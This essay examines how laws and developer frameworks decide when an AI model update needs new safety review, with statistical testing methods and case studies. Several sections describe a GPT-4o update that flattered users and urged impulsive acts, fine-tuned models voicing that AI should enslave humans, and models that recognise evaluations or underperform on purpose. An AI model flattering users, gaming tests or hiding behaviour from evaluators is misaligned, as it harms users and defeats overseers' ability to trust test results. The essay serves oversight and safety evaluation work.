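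OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is weaker than the code on this point because it makes such tests optional. The code lets a company choose its trigger points but requires at least one. Poorly chosen trigger points could still make the tests ineffective. A company that tested a model only every three months, for example, could release several updates between tests.

The code also requires a company to send the AI Office an updated report every six months, with the results of a full review, on any model that is among its most capable on the market, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. OpenAI's three exceptions come from this rule.

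The code's exception for unchanged models is narrower than OpenAI's, which covers models that have not *materially* changed. Under the code's wording, a model does not qualify if its capabilities, tendencies or available tools have changed at all. With the deadline, the AI Office should therefore learn of a wrongly classified update within six months. But the deadline applies only to a company's most capable models, and a model may have lost that status by the time its report is due.

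### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The code's nearest equivalent to a negative screening decision is a finding that a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with another, which the code calls a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have completed a full review that found its risks acceptable, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

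A company makes the comparison separately for each risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The new model must meet three conditions:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, give or take a negligible error. The company may disregard a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
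- The company knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

This test is more demanding than those in the developers' own frameworks. It requires benchmark scores, not just the company's judgment that the new model is much like the last one. The company also has to leave a margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

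But a model that passes is spared much of the outside scrutiny that might show the finding to be wrong. The company no longer has to involve independent evaluators in testing the model for that risk, give them free access after release to look for it, or publish a summary of the Model Report. The AI Office still receives the company's justification, but it would have less help from outsiders in spotting any error.

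If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. The code is unclear about whether a model that passed by comparison can become the reference for the next model. If it can, several minor gains could add up to a large one.

### Who can challenge a decision in the EU

Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it has much more information than the public. In the Model Report, its AI Office sees the conditions that would undo the company's justification and can check later updates against them. OpenAI does not promise to publish those conditions. The report also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, which gives the Office some warning of updates, including ones the company may later consider immaterial.

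Companies must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and be able to show them to the Office on request. A decision that an update needs no new review is presumably one of them.

Outsiders get much less. A company has to publish summaries of its reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code has no procedure for researchers or the public to dispute a classification. Independent evaluators can gather evidence, though. Unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer, the company must give enough of them free access to its most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who found a large jump in hacking ability after a supposedly minor update could publish that result, and the AI Office could then ask the company to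 explain it.

### When a changed model becomes someone else's

The Commission's guidelines deal with the separate question of whether a modified model is legally a new one. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, a model always counts as the same model if the original developer trains it further or has someone else do so on its behalf. The developer's duties still apply, because they last for the model's whole life. But no amount of extra training automatically requires the developer to start again, so the developer always has to judge whether the training has undermined its earlier conclusions.

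Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training computation, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission chose a high threshold so that most fine-tuning would not create new legal duties. That is sensible for a small business adapting a model to its own documents, but brief training on virology could matter far more than its share of computation suggests.

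### California's undefined term

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents).

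The basic report includes the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information meets the requirement.

The statute defines twelve terms, but not "substantially modified". A large developer must describe in its published framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer therefore both writes and applies the test, and the statute sets no minimum standard for it. A developer could promise to publish a report whenever it considered a model "significantly more capable", which would describe its method but not help outsiders predict when it would publish one.

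There is a case for this arrangement. A legal definition based on computing power would probably have become outdated just as Anthropic's fourfold trigger did, and the legislature would have found it harder to replace than Anthropic did. Because a developer has to publish its test, others can criticize it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

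The drawback is clearer when someone wants to challenge a classification. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. If a developer ignores its own published test, the case is fairly simple, because failing to comply with the framework is a violation. If the developer follows a test that is far too lenient, the attorney general would have to argue that "substantially modified" has an ordinary meaning that a company can't narrow. A court might agree, because the duty to publish a report is separate from the duty to describe the test, and the statute calls for a liberal construction that serves its purposes. But the developer could reply that the legislature left the determination to the company. A vague test is therefore safer for a developer than a precise one, as it is under voluntary rules.

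California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". One factor is whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department has no such duty for the term "substantially modified", though outside verification would be at least as useful there.

Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report, but the statute's penalties apply only to large ones. An update that only the company's staff use does not require a transparency report, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. Large developers send confidential summaries of any risk assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

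The trigger itself also does not require new tests. A large developer summarises the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so if the framework did not call for any, the developer has none to summarise. Readers might at least be able to tell from the report that the developer had done no testing.

Employees may be the most likely source of a challenge. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they have reasonable cause to believe their company has broken the law and tell the attorney general. Some of them will know which updates the company discussed and decided not to report.

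### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same trigger as California's law and also leaves it undefined. Unlike California's law, it requires large developers to describe their test "in detail". The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

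A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could fill the gap. It may adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. These powers look broad enough for the office to define "substantially modified", or to require developers to list the updates they decided not to report, though the office has no duty to do either.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using the same core template. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again uses "substantially modified version" as the trigger and does not define it. The section on reports has no later start date, so developers will have to report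 on substantially modified models from 2027. They do not have to publish a framework explaining their test until 2028, but large developers that comply with California's law will already have published one.

Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers starting in 2028, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section that contains the trigger, so the audit should cover a missing report on a modified model. Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the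 audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill requires more outside checking than California or New York does, but an auditor might not examine an update until many months after its release, when the developer has already replaced it. The auditor would also probably apply the developer's own test, and so might find that the company had correctly followed a bad rule. As in New York, penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and only the attorney general can seek them.

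A future federal law could weaken Illinois's requirement that developers report on modified models. The state can designate a federal law that developers may follow instead of the Illinois act. That law must address the same risks and require comparable incident reporting and audits, but it does not have to require reports on modified models. California and New York have similar provisions, but theirs cover only incident reporting.

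### One update under four laws

Suppose a large developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer now trains it further with 10²⁵ operations, 5% of the original amount, and gives it a tool for running code on other computers. The figures are invented, but this is an ordinary kind of update.

| Law | What makes the update significant | Duty if the developer finds it significant | Duty if it does not | Who can object officially |
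|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | It materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | Full review before release; updated report to the AI Office | Light-touch evaluations at the company's trigger points; six-monthly report if no exception applies | European Commission |
| California | It makes the model "substantially modified", under a test the developer describes | Public report by the day of release | None | Attorney general |
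| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California, unless the state office adopts a definition | Public report by the day of release | None | Attorney general |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Same as California, but with no published test required until 2028 | Public report by the day of release, with machine-readable risk summaries | None at the time; an auditor may question it from 2028 | Attorney general |

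The developer could in good faith reach different answers under EU and California law. If it had told the AI Office that the original model was safe because the model couldn't act on other computers, the new tool would remove that justification, and the developer would need a full review before release. In California, it might conclude that the model was not substantially modified because the weights had barely changed. Conversely, extensive retraining to improve a model's translation might require a report in California but leave the EU justification intact.

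The laws also differ in how they treat new tools. The EU code lists them as a possible reason for a new review. The state laws mention fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but only to explain how to add up a model's training computation. A developer could therefore argue that a new tool does not modify the model at all. But California and New York define an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the tools connected to it, so the statutes do not settle whether adding a tool modifies the model.

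The extra 5% of training makes no difference in this example because the model was already well above every threshold. But it would bring a model that started at 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations to about 1.02 × 10²⁶, making it a frontier model under all three state laws. The developer would then have to publish a report on a new frontier model, and wouldn't need to decide whether the modification was substantial.

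The figure would also matter if a different company did the extra training. Under the EU guidelines, that company would not become a provider, because the extra training is only 5% of the original computation, far below the one-third threshold. But if the company could not estimate the original computation, a fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would apply. The extra training took 10²⁵ operations, about three times that threshold, so the same training would make the company a provider. The tool would not affect the calculation in either case.

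## How to measure whether an update is significant

The developer in that example could easily calculate its 5% of extra training, but that figure would be almost no help in judging whether the model had become more dangerous. To judge that, the developer has to compare the new version with an earlier one, and the laws and frameworks give little guidance on how to do this well. Medical researchers have used suitable methods for decades, and several recent papers adapt them to AI models. Together, these papers suggest that the developer should record what changed, fix a baseline, choose tests that match the risks and set a limit on acceptable change. It should then search hard for the worst behaviour before deciding whether the update needs a full review.

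### Record what changed

The record should cover every kind of change described earlier, including those that leave the weights alone. Training computation is the easiest item to record, because it is a single number that the developer already knows. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, treats an update's computation, cost and amount of data as proxies for changes in behaviour. A proxy saves a lot of testing, but only if experiments have shown that it predicts how the model will change. The relationship between computation and behaviour is likely to differ between training methods, since some need far less computation than others. It also depends on whether the update adds or removes an ability, because removing one is much easier.

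Measuring training computation misses updates that involve no training, such as rewriting a system prompt, connecting a browser, removing a filter or opening a model to the public. Pacchiardi and colleagues class better prompts and tools as changes to the system around the model, though they note that these may improve performance. For safety, it hardly matters whether a new ability comes from the weights or from a tool, although the distinction may be right for deciding whether a company has legally made a new model. Wider access is even harder to measure, because the model hasn't changed and should score the same on every test. The developer has to estimate who the new users are and what some of them might attempt.

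Effective compute, the measure behind Anthropic's old fourfold trigger, misses the same changes.

An engineer's description of an update can mislead too. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) compares several ways of making small classifiers more efficient. Storing the weights at lower precision barely changed accuracy, but another compression method, which an engineer might also have assumed was safe, lowered it by a median of 14 percentage points.

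### Fix the baseline

The developer should keep an exact copy of the baseline and rerun it alongside the new version. The baseline's old scores may not be comparable, because the test conditions may have changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the scores of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

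The developer should also run the baseline model twice and compare the replies, to learn how much they differ when the model has not changed. In open-ended chat, Usama and Qadir (2026) found in *Where Did the Update Go?* that the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's replies changed when only the way the computer grouped requests for processing was different. If 15% of replies changed after an update, a developer without this comparison could not tell whether the update had any effect.

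The safest baseline is usually the last version that had a full review, so that the comparison includes any small changes since then. Researchers who study fine-tuning often use a different baseline. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each harmful round of training with a similar but harmless one, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of training itself. Kaplan's main comparisons use the same design.

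Comparing an updated model with a control fine-tuned on harmless data is a good way to find out what caused a change, but a poor basis for deciding whether to release the model. When Kaplan fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model on correct medical advice, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. The rate for a Qwen model with its reasoning switched off fell by 31 points. These were exploratory results from only 35 requests, but they agree with earlier research in which harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals. The comparison would subtract this loss, although users of the updated model would still be exposed to it.

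### Choose tests that match the risks

Each of the common measures misses something important, so a developer needs more than one.

| Measure | Useful for | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Spotting large training runs before any testing | Prompts, tools, computation per answer, safeguards and access; brief training on a dangerous subject |
| Effective compute | Comparing models trained by different methods | Prompts, tools, safeguards and access; fine-tuning gains that are hard to convert into computation |
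| General benchmark scores | Noticing broad gains in ability | Narrow gains; changes in behaviour; gains and losses that cancel out |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measuring whether a model could help cause a particular harm | Dangers nobody has written a test for; abilities that testers fail to draw out |
| Behavioural tests | Measuring what a model tends to do, such as deceive users or resist shutdown | Rare behaviour; models that act differently when they recognise a test |
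| Safeguard tests | Checking that refusals and filters still stop misuse | New kinds of attack; growth in the ability behind the safeguard |

Usama and Qadir's experiments suggest that testing mainly the subject of an update is too narrow. They gave models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters a series of narrow updates, such as extra training in medicine or law, and compared the models' answers before and after, mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. When an update taught a subject or a policy using LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, only about 7–36% of the changed answers were in the area that the update was supposed to affect.

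A developer that looked only at average scores would have missed most of these changes. After the medical and legal updates to the two main models, accuracy outside the target area moved by at most 1.3 points, but 7–13% of the answers there switched between right and wrong. Most of these switches were presumably harmless.

Changes in behaviour can also spread beyond the task a model was trained on. In the best-known experiment, which Kaplan summarises, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it began saying, in response to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rates can be low. When another researcher repeated the training on nine open models, 0.68% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% without that training.

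Kaplan's own experiments found larger effects. He fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful, then tested whether the models would accept extra resources or powers their task did not require. When all the medical answers were harmful, Llama gave the acceptable reply 31 percentage points less often than after training on correct advice. Qwen, with its reasoning off, gave it 43 points less often. In a preliminary run, an overall score for seven kinds of behaviour had not changed, because the effect was concentrated in a few of them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions.

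Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied. Small details of the training data, such as the length of the answers, changed the results. This brittleness is somewhat reassuring for a developer whose fine-tuning data is harmless. But if such details can determine whether the problem appears, the developer has to test for it, because reading a description of the update can't rule it out.

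The choice of tests also depends on what the comparison is for. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare broad profiles of ability because they want to know when a modified model has become a different one. By that standard, a model that improves at only a few specific tasks is still the same model. This would be a serious gap in a safety decision, because one of those tasks might be growing a dangerous virus.

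### Set the limit before testing

Suppose a developer tests the old and new versions of a model on separate sets of 200 independent questions about laboratory work, and the score rises from 50% to 56%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much chance alone tends to move it, is about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 10 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 16. Because this range includes zero, the developer can truthfully report no statistically significant difference, but the result is also compatible with a large increase in a dangerous ability. If the true rise were 3 points, a test of this size would detect it only about 9% of the time.

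Medical researchers have often confused failing to find a difference between treatments with showing that they are equivalent. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the researchers made this mistake.

The confusion also rewards weak testing, because the fewer questions a developer asks, the less likely it is to find a significant difference. A non-inferiority test reverses the incentive. The developer first sets a margin, the largest worsening it will accept, and must show that any true worsening is smaller than that margin. If it asks too few questions, the update will probably fail the test.

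Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a website for planning clinical trials, gives a standard formula for the number of questions. If both versions have the same true score *p* and the margin is *d*, each version needs

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The first term, *z*₁, depends on how often the developer is willing to pass an update whose true rise in score equals the margin. If it accepts a 5% chance, *z*₁ is 1.645. The second, *z*₂, depends on the test's power, which is how often an unchanged model should pass. For 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.842. The expression 2*p*(1 − *p*) represents the random variation in the two scores, which is greatest when they are near 50%. At 50%, ruling out a 3-point rise requires an *n* of 6.18 × 0.5 / 0.0009, or about 3,435 questions per version. With only 200 questions per version, an unchanged model would pass about 15% of the time.

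The formula assumes that the new version is no more capable than the old one. If it is 1 point more capable, only 2 points of the margin are left, and the number of questions needed rises to about 7,700. Scores far from 50% vary less, so fewer questions are enough. Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023), in *artbin*, calculate that each group needs 457 people for a 5-point margin and scores of 90%, whereas the formula gives about 1,240 for the same margin and scores of 50%.

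The margin has the largest effect on the number of questions needed. Halving it quadruples that number, while widening it from 3 points to 8 reduces the number from 3,435 to about 480. Eight points is the median in 58 trials covered by *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, but a margin that is acceptable for a drug with milder side effects may be far too wide for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to choose a wide margin, and if it chooses after seeing the results, it can make almost any update pass. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* therefore recommends that researchers specify and justify the margin in advance. For an AI model, one reasonable basis would be the distance between the baseline's score and the developer's warning level. A model 20 points below that level could be given a wider margin than one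 4 points below.

A developer can reduce the number of questions needed by giving both versions the same ones, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Some questions are hard for both versions, and comparing the answers question by question cancels out this shared difficulty. The number needed then depends on how often only one version is right. If their answers are unrelated and both score 50%, this happens on half the questions, and the developer still needs 3,435. If it happens on 10%, which is within the range that Usama and Qadir found outside the areas their updates targeted, about 690 questions are enough.

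Asking each question several times also helps when a model's answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, averaging six answers to each question reduces the variance of the score by more than half. Related questions make the score less precise. On a reading test in which many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The developer would need about nine times as many questions to get the precision it thought it had.

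Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compared two release rules in a simulation. The update made a model worse in one of 32 areas, each with 512 test questions, and the harm was a tenth larger than the allowed margin. A rule that released the update unless it detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials. A non-inferiority rule, which releases an update only if the results show that any harm is smaller than the margin, released it in 2.6%. Harm so close to the margin would have been hard to detect with any test, but the non-inferiority rule can stop an update without detecting harm.

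This protection requires many questions per test when there are many risks to check. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Raising that 1% to 80% would take about 8,600 questions per test for each version. A developer would do better to concentrate its questions on the risks where the baseline is close to a warning level.

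Even a large test proves little if it can't detect a real change. If both versions answer nearly every question in a biology test correctly, their scores will be about equal even if the new one has improved a lot. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* warns of the same problem in medicine. Kaplan addressed it by deliberately making models worse by known amounts and checking that the tests detected the difference. Developers could check their light-touch evaluations the same way.

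### Look for the worst behaviour

OpenAI tests a model at its highest settings and also adapts its tests of dangerous abilities to the access it plans to give. For example, it fine-tunes a model whose weights it intends to release. A developer comparing two versions should put the same effort into testing both. Otherwise a better prompt could make the new version look more capable than it is, or a careless test could make it look safe.

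The settings that bring out a model's greatest abilities may not bring out its worst behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on medical advice that was 75% harmful, then tested the same weights with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the model's answers about extra resources and powers were about 1 point worse than the control's, which is within the noise, but with reasoning off they were 30 points worse. Harmful answers to new medical questions rose from 2% to 42%. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid most of the change. Kaplan tested only one small reasoning model, so the effect may differ in frontier models. But many products let users or businesses reduce reasoning, so a developer that tested only the highest setting could miss a change those users would see.

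Some models can also recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. A model can contain this information without acting on it, and researchers disagree about how much it affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Kaplan cites a study that found little effect on behaviour when models said they were being tested. In his own data, the questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much change as the others.

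The problem is worse for screening when the new version recognises tests more often than the old one. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked two Claude models after each session whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer that only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

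Kaplan points out that an AI judge's biases largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, as long as they are the same both times. But the tested model's growing ability to recognise tests doesn't cancel out, so a new version that behaves better in testing may be safer, or may just be better at noticing when it is being tested. OpenAI has a similar concern about models that deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Its framework calls for testing methods that overcome this, or for a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

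Real requests avoid some of these problems because they don't look like tests. Usama and Qadir propose running both versions on users' requests and counting how often their decisions differ outside the area the developer declared before training, which requires no answer key. For updates they had trained to stay close to the old model, a few hundred to a few thousand requests were enough to show that fewer than 5% of those decisions had changed. But the method did not work for open-ended chat, where even an unchanged model's answers vary too much. It also counts every changed decision equally, and ordinary users rarely ask about nerve agents, so developers would still need tests for the most serious risks.

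### Decide with incomplete evidence

The results may show whether a risk has grown by more than the margin, but they will often be inconclusive. Zhang, Wu and Qian treat an inconclusive result as a failure and keep the old version in service. When they tried this on models that recognise handwritten digits, they kept the old version every time, even when the new one was more accurate on average, because the tests were too small. A developer could instead run a larger test or a full review, but it should not count an inconclusive result as a pass.

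A developer should not adjust a model and repeat the same test until it passes. In one simulation, a developer tested 100 harmful versions and released any that passed. It released a harmful version 97.5% of the time, compared with 3.0% when the test accounted for the number of attempts.

Passing the light-touch tests lowers the probability in the earlier rule for when a full review is worth its cost. If serious hazards are rare and the tests raise few false alarms, the review is now worth doing when

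*p* × (1 − *s*) × *r* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability, before any testing, that the update adds a serious hazard, and *s* is the probability that the light-touch tests would catch it. *r* is the probability that a full review would catch the hazard in time if those tests missed it. As before, *H* is the harm and *C* is the cost of the review.

In the invented example from earlier, a review costs $2 million and the harm is $10 billion. Suppose also that one update in 1,000 adds a serious hazard and that a full review would catch half of the hazards that the light-touch tests miss. If those tests catch 80% of hazards, the review prevents an expected $1 million of harm, so the developer should skip it. If the model recognises the tests and they catch only 50%, the review prevents an expected $2.5 million of harm, so the developer should do it. The decision changes when *s*, the share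 of hazards the tests catch, falls below 60%.

Developers don't know *s* that precisely. They could estimate it by planting known hazards in test models, as Kaplan did, and counting how many their light-touch tests catch, although real hazards may be harder to find than planted ones. They know even less about *r*, because a full review may miss the same hazards as the light-touch tests, especially if the model recognises both as tests. There is no good record of how many past updates added a serious hazard, so *p* is largely a guess, and estimates of *H* could differ by a factor of a thousand. *C*, the only cost that developers are certain to pay, is also the only one of these quantities for which they have a fairly good estimate.

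## Releases where the developer's classification was disputed

There is no good record of past mistakes, so the best evidence on how developers classify updates is a handful of cases in which users, critics or the company itself later disputed the decision. In some cases the developer missed a hazard, and people used a model that was worse, or had weaker safeguards, than anyone had intended. In others the developer may have tested the change well but did not publish the document outsiders needed to judge the decision. Neither a missing document nor a long one proves whether there was a hazard.

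### GPT-4o and the "fairly subtle" update

The flattering version of GPT-4o is the best-documented missed hazard, because OpenAI explained what it had known before the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

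Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings made this worse because people sometimes prefer to be agreed with. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI expected a "fairly subtle update," did not announce it proactively, and gave little detail in its release notes about what had changed. At the time, the company published system cards for "big new launches" and ran its tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, on models that might be at the frontier.

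OpenAI still put the update through automated tests of ability and personality, safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users, and a trial with a small number of real users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company tested for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress, not to block a release.

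OpenAI's own expert testers were the first to object. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy and several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The hazard therefore lasted less than a week, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

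Willison (2025), a software developer and widely read blogger, criticised OpenAI's earlier statement as "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer one that followed on 2 May. In it, OpenAI said that releasing the update had been the wrong decision. It promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when trial results looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Outside interest continued after the flattery stopped. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare OpenAI's statements with its actions, following an article by Kashmir Hill about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

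If OpenAI had classified the update as significant and given it a full safety review, the review would probably still have missed the sycophancy, because the tests it would have added cover weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and no rule that let testers with concerns stop a launch. Either would have helped, however the company classified the update. The classification still did some harm, because outsiders have no reason to examine a change that isn't announced.

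In August 2026, the revised GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly in simulated conversations about self-harm, but trials with real users conflicted with those results, and OpenAI again relied on the trials. This time the trials counted bad responses rather than measuring whether users were pleased, which makes them much better evidence, though a trial can still miss a rare failure.

### Disputes about missing documents

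Mahajan and his co-author complained that OpenAI's system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking and not GPT-5.4 Pro. No one showed that Pro was dangerous, though people outside OpenAI could not rule that out.

GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model from 2025, illustrates what outsiders lose in such a case. OpenAI reported that it was substantially better than GPT-4o at building websites, and that paid graders preferred its sites 80% of the time. When the model came to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported two scores for its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini, and 0.96 on jailbreak prompts collected from people.

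VentureBeat took the second score as a sign of more robust safety in typical use. That may be right, but someone seeking help with a weapon is not a typical user, and the first score could matter more for that risk. A developer claiming the model was as safe as its predecessors and a critic disputing that could each have cited a different test. Both scores were public, so readers could at least see that they conflicted.

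In February 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which had misquoted the company's earlier promise to report on sabotage risk. The card had applied the promise to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic noted in the change log that the promise covered "all future *frontier* models". The correction appears honest, since it restored the original wording. It also means that Anthropic would not need to report on a cheap, fast model that overtook Opus 4.5, as small models tend to do within a year or so, if it did not consider that model a frontier model.

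### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that block a model's answer when it might help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on conversations with a large group of outside contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap began when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards.

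The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which accidentally switched off the classifiers. It also turned off logging, so Anthropic's normal monitoring did not detect the problem for almost a year. Lü (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives figures of about 50,000 contractors and about 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic never classified this change. Nobody had decided to give 50,000 people the model without its filters, so nobody asked whether the earlier safety assessment still held for them. Any assessment that assumed the filters were running was wrong about those conversations from the first day. A review that starts only when staff notice a change will miss changes they don't know about, however well "significant" is defined. An automatic check that the filters were running would have caught this one.

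Anthropic later reviewed the episode and found no evidence of misuse. This is only partly reassuring because logging was off, so the company may have had much less to search than usual. Some record of the exchanges did survive, since the company could count them.

Anthropic published the failure in its Risk Report of August 2026, about four months after the gap closed. Most press coverage focused on other parts of the report, and The Next Web objected that this failure was the most serious thing in it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) credits the company with disclosing a lot that it did not have to. The credit seems deserved overall, but less so for this failure, because Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to cover noteworthy lapses in its safeguards, including temporary ones.

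Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic had revised a February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The change appears in the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which suggests that the missing filters were the reason. If so, the original rating relied on a safeguard that was not working for everyone.

### Anthropic's Model 1 and Model 2

The same report revealed two unreleased Anthropic models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest public model. Staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

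Anthropic classified Model 2 as a noticeable improvement for internal work, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This comparison is not very informative because the earlier jump was enormous. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had called that jump "a striking leap" on many benchmarks. Mowshowitz estimates that it was equivalent to several ordinary releases, so a model could improve by much less and still be more than one release ahead of anything the public had.

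Under its policy, Anthropic itself decides whether an unreleased model belongs in a Risk Report. It must include the model if it determines that the risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier Risk Report. It may also include a model voluntarily, for example to contribute to public discussion, and it specifies that doing so creates no further obligations.

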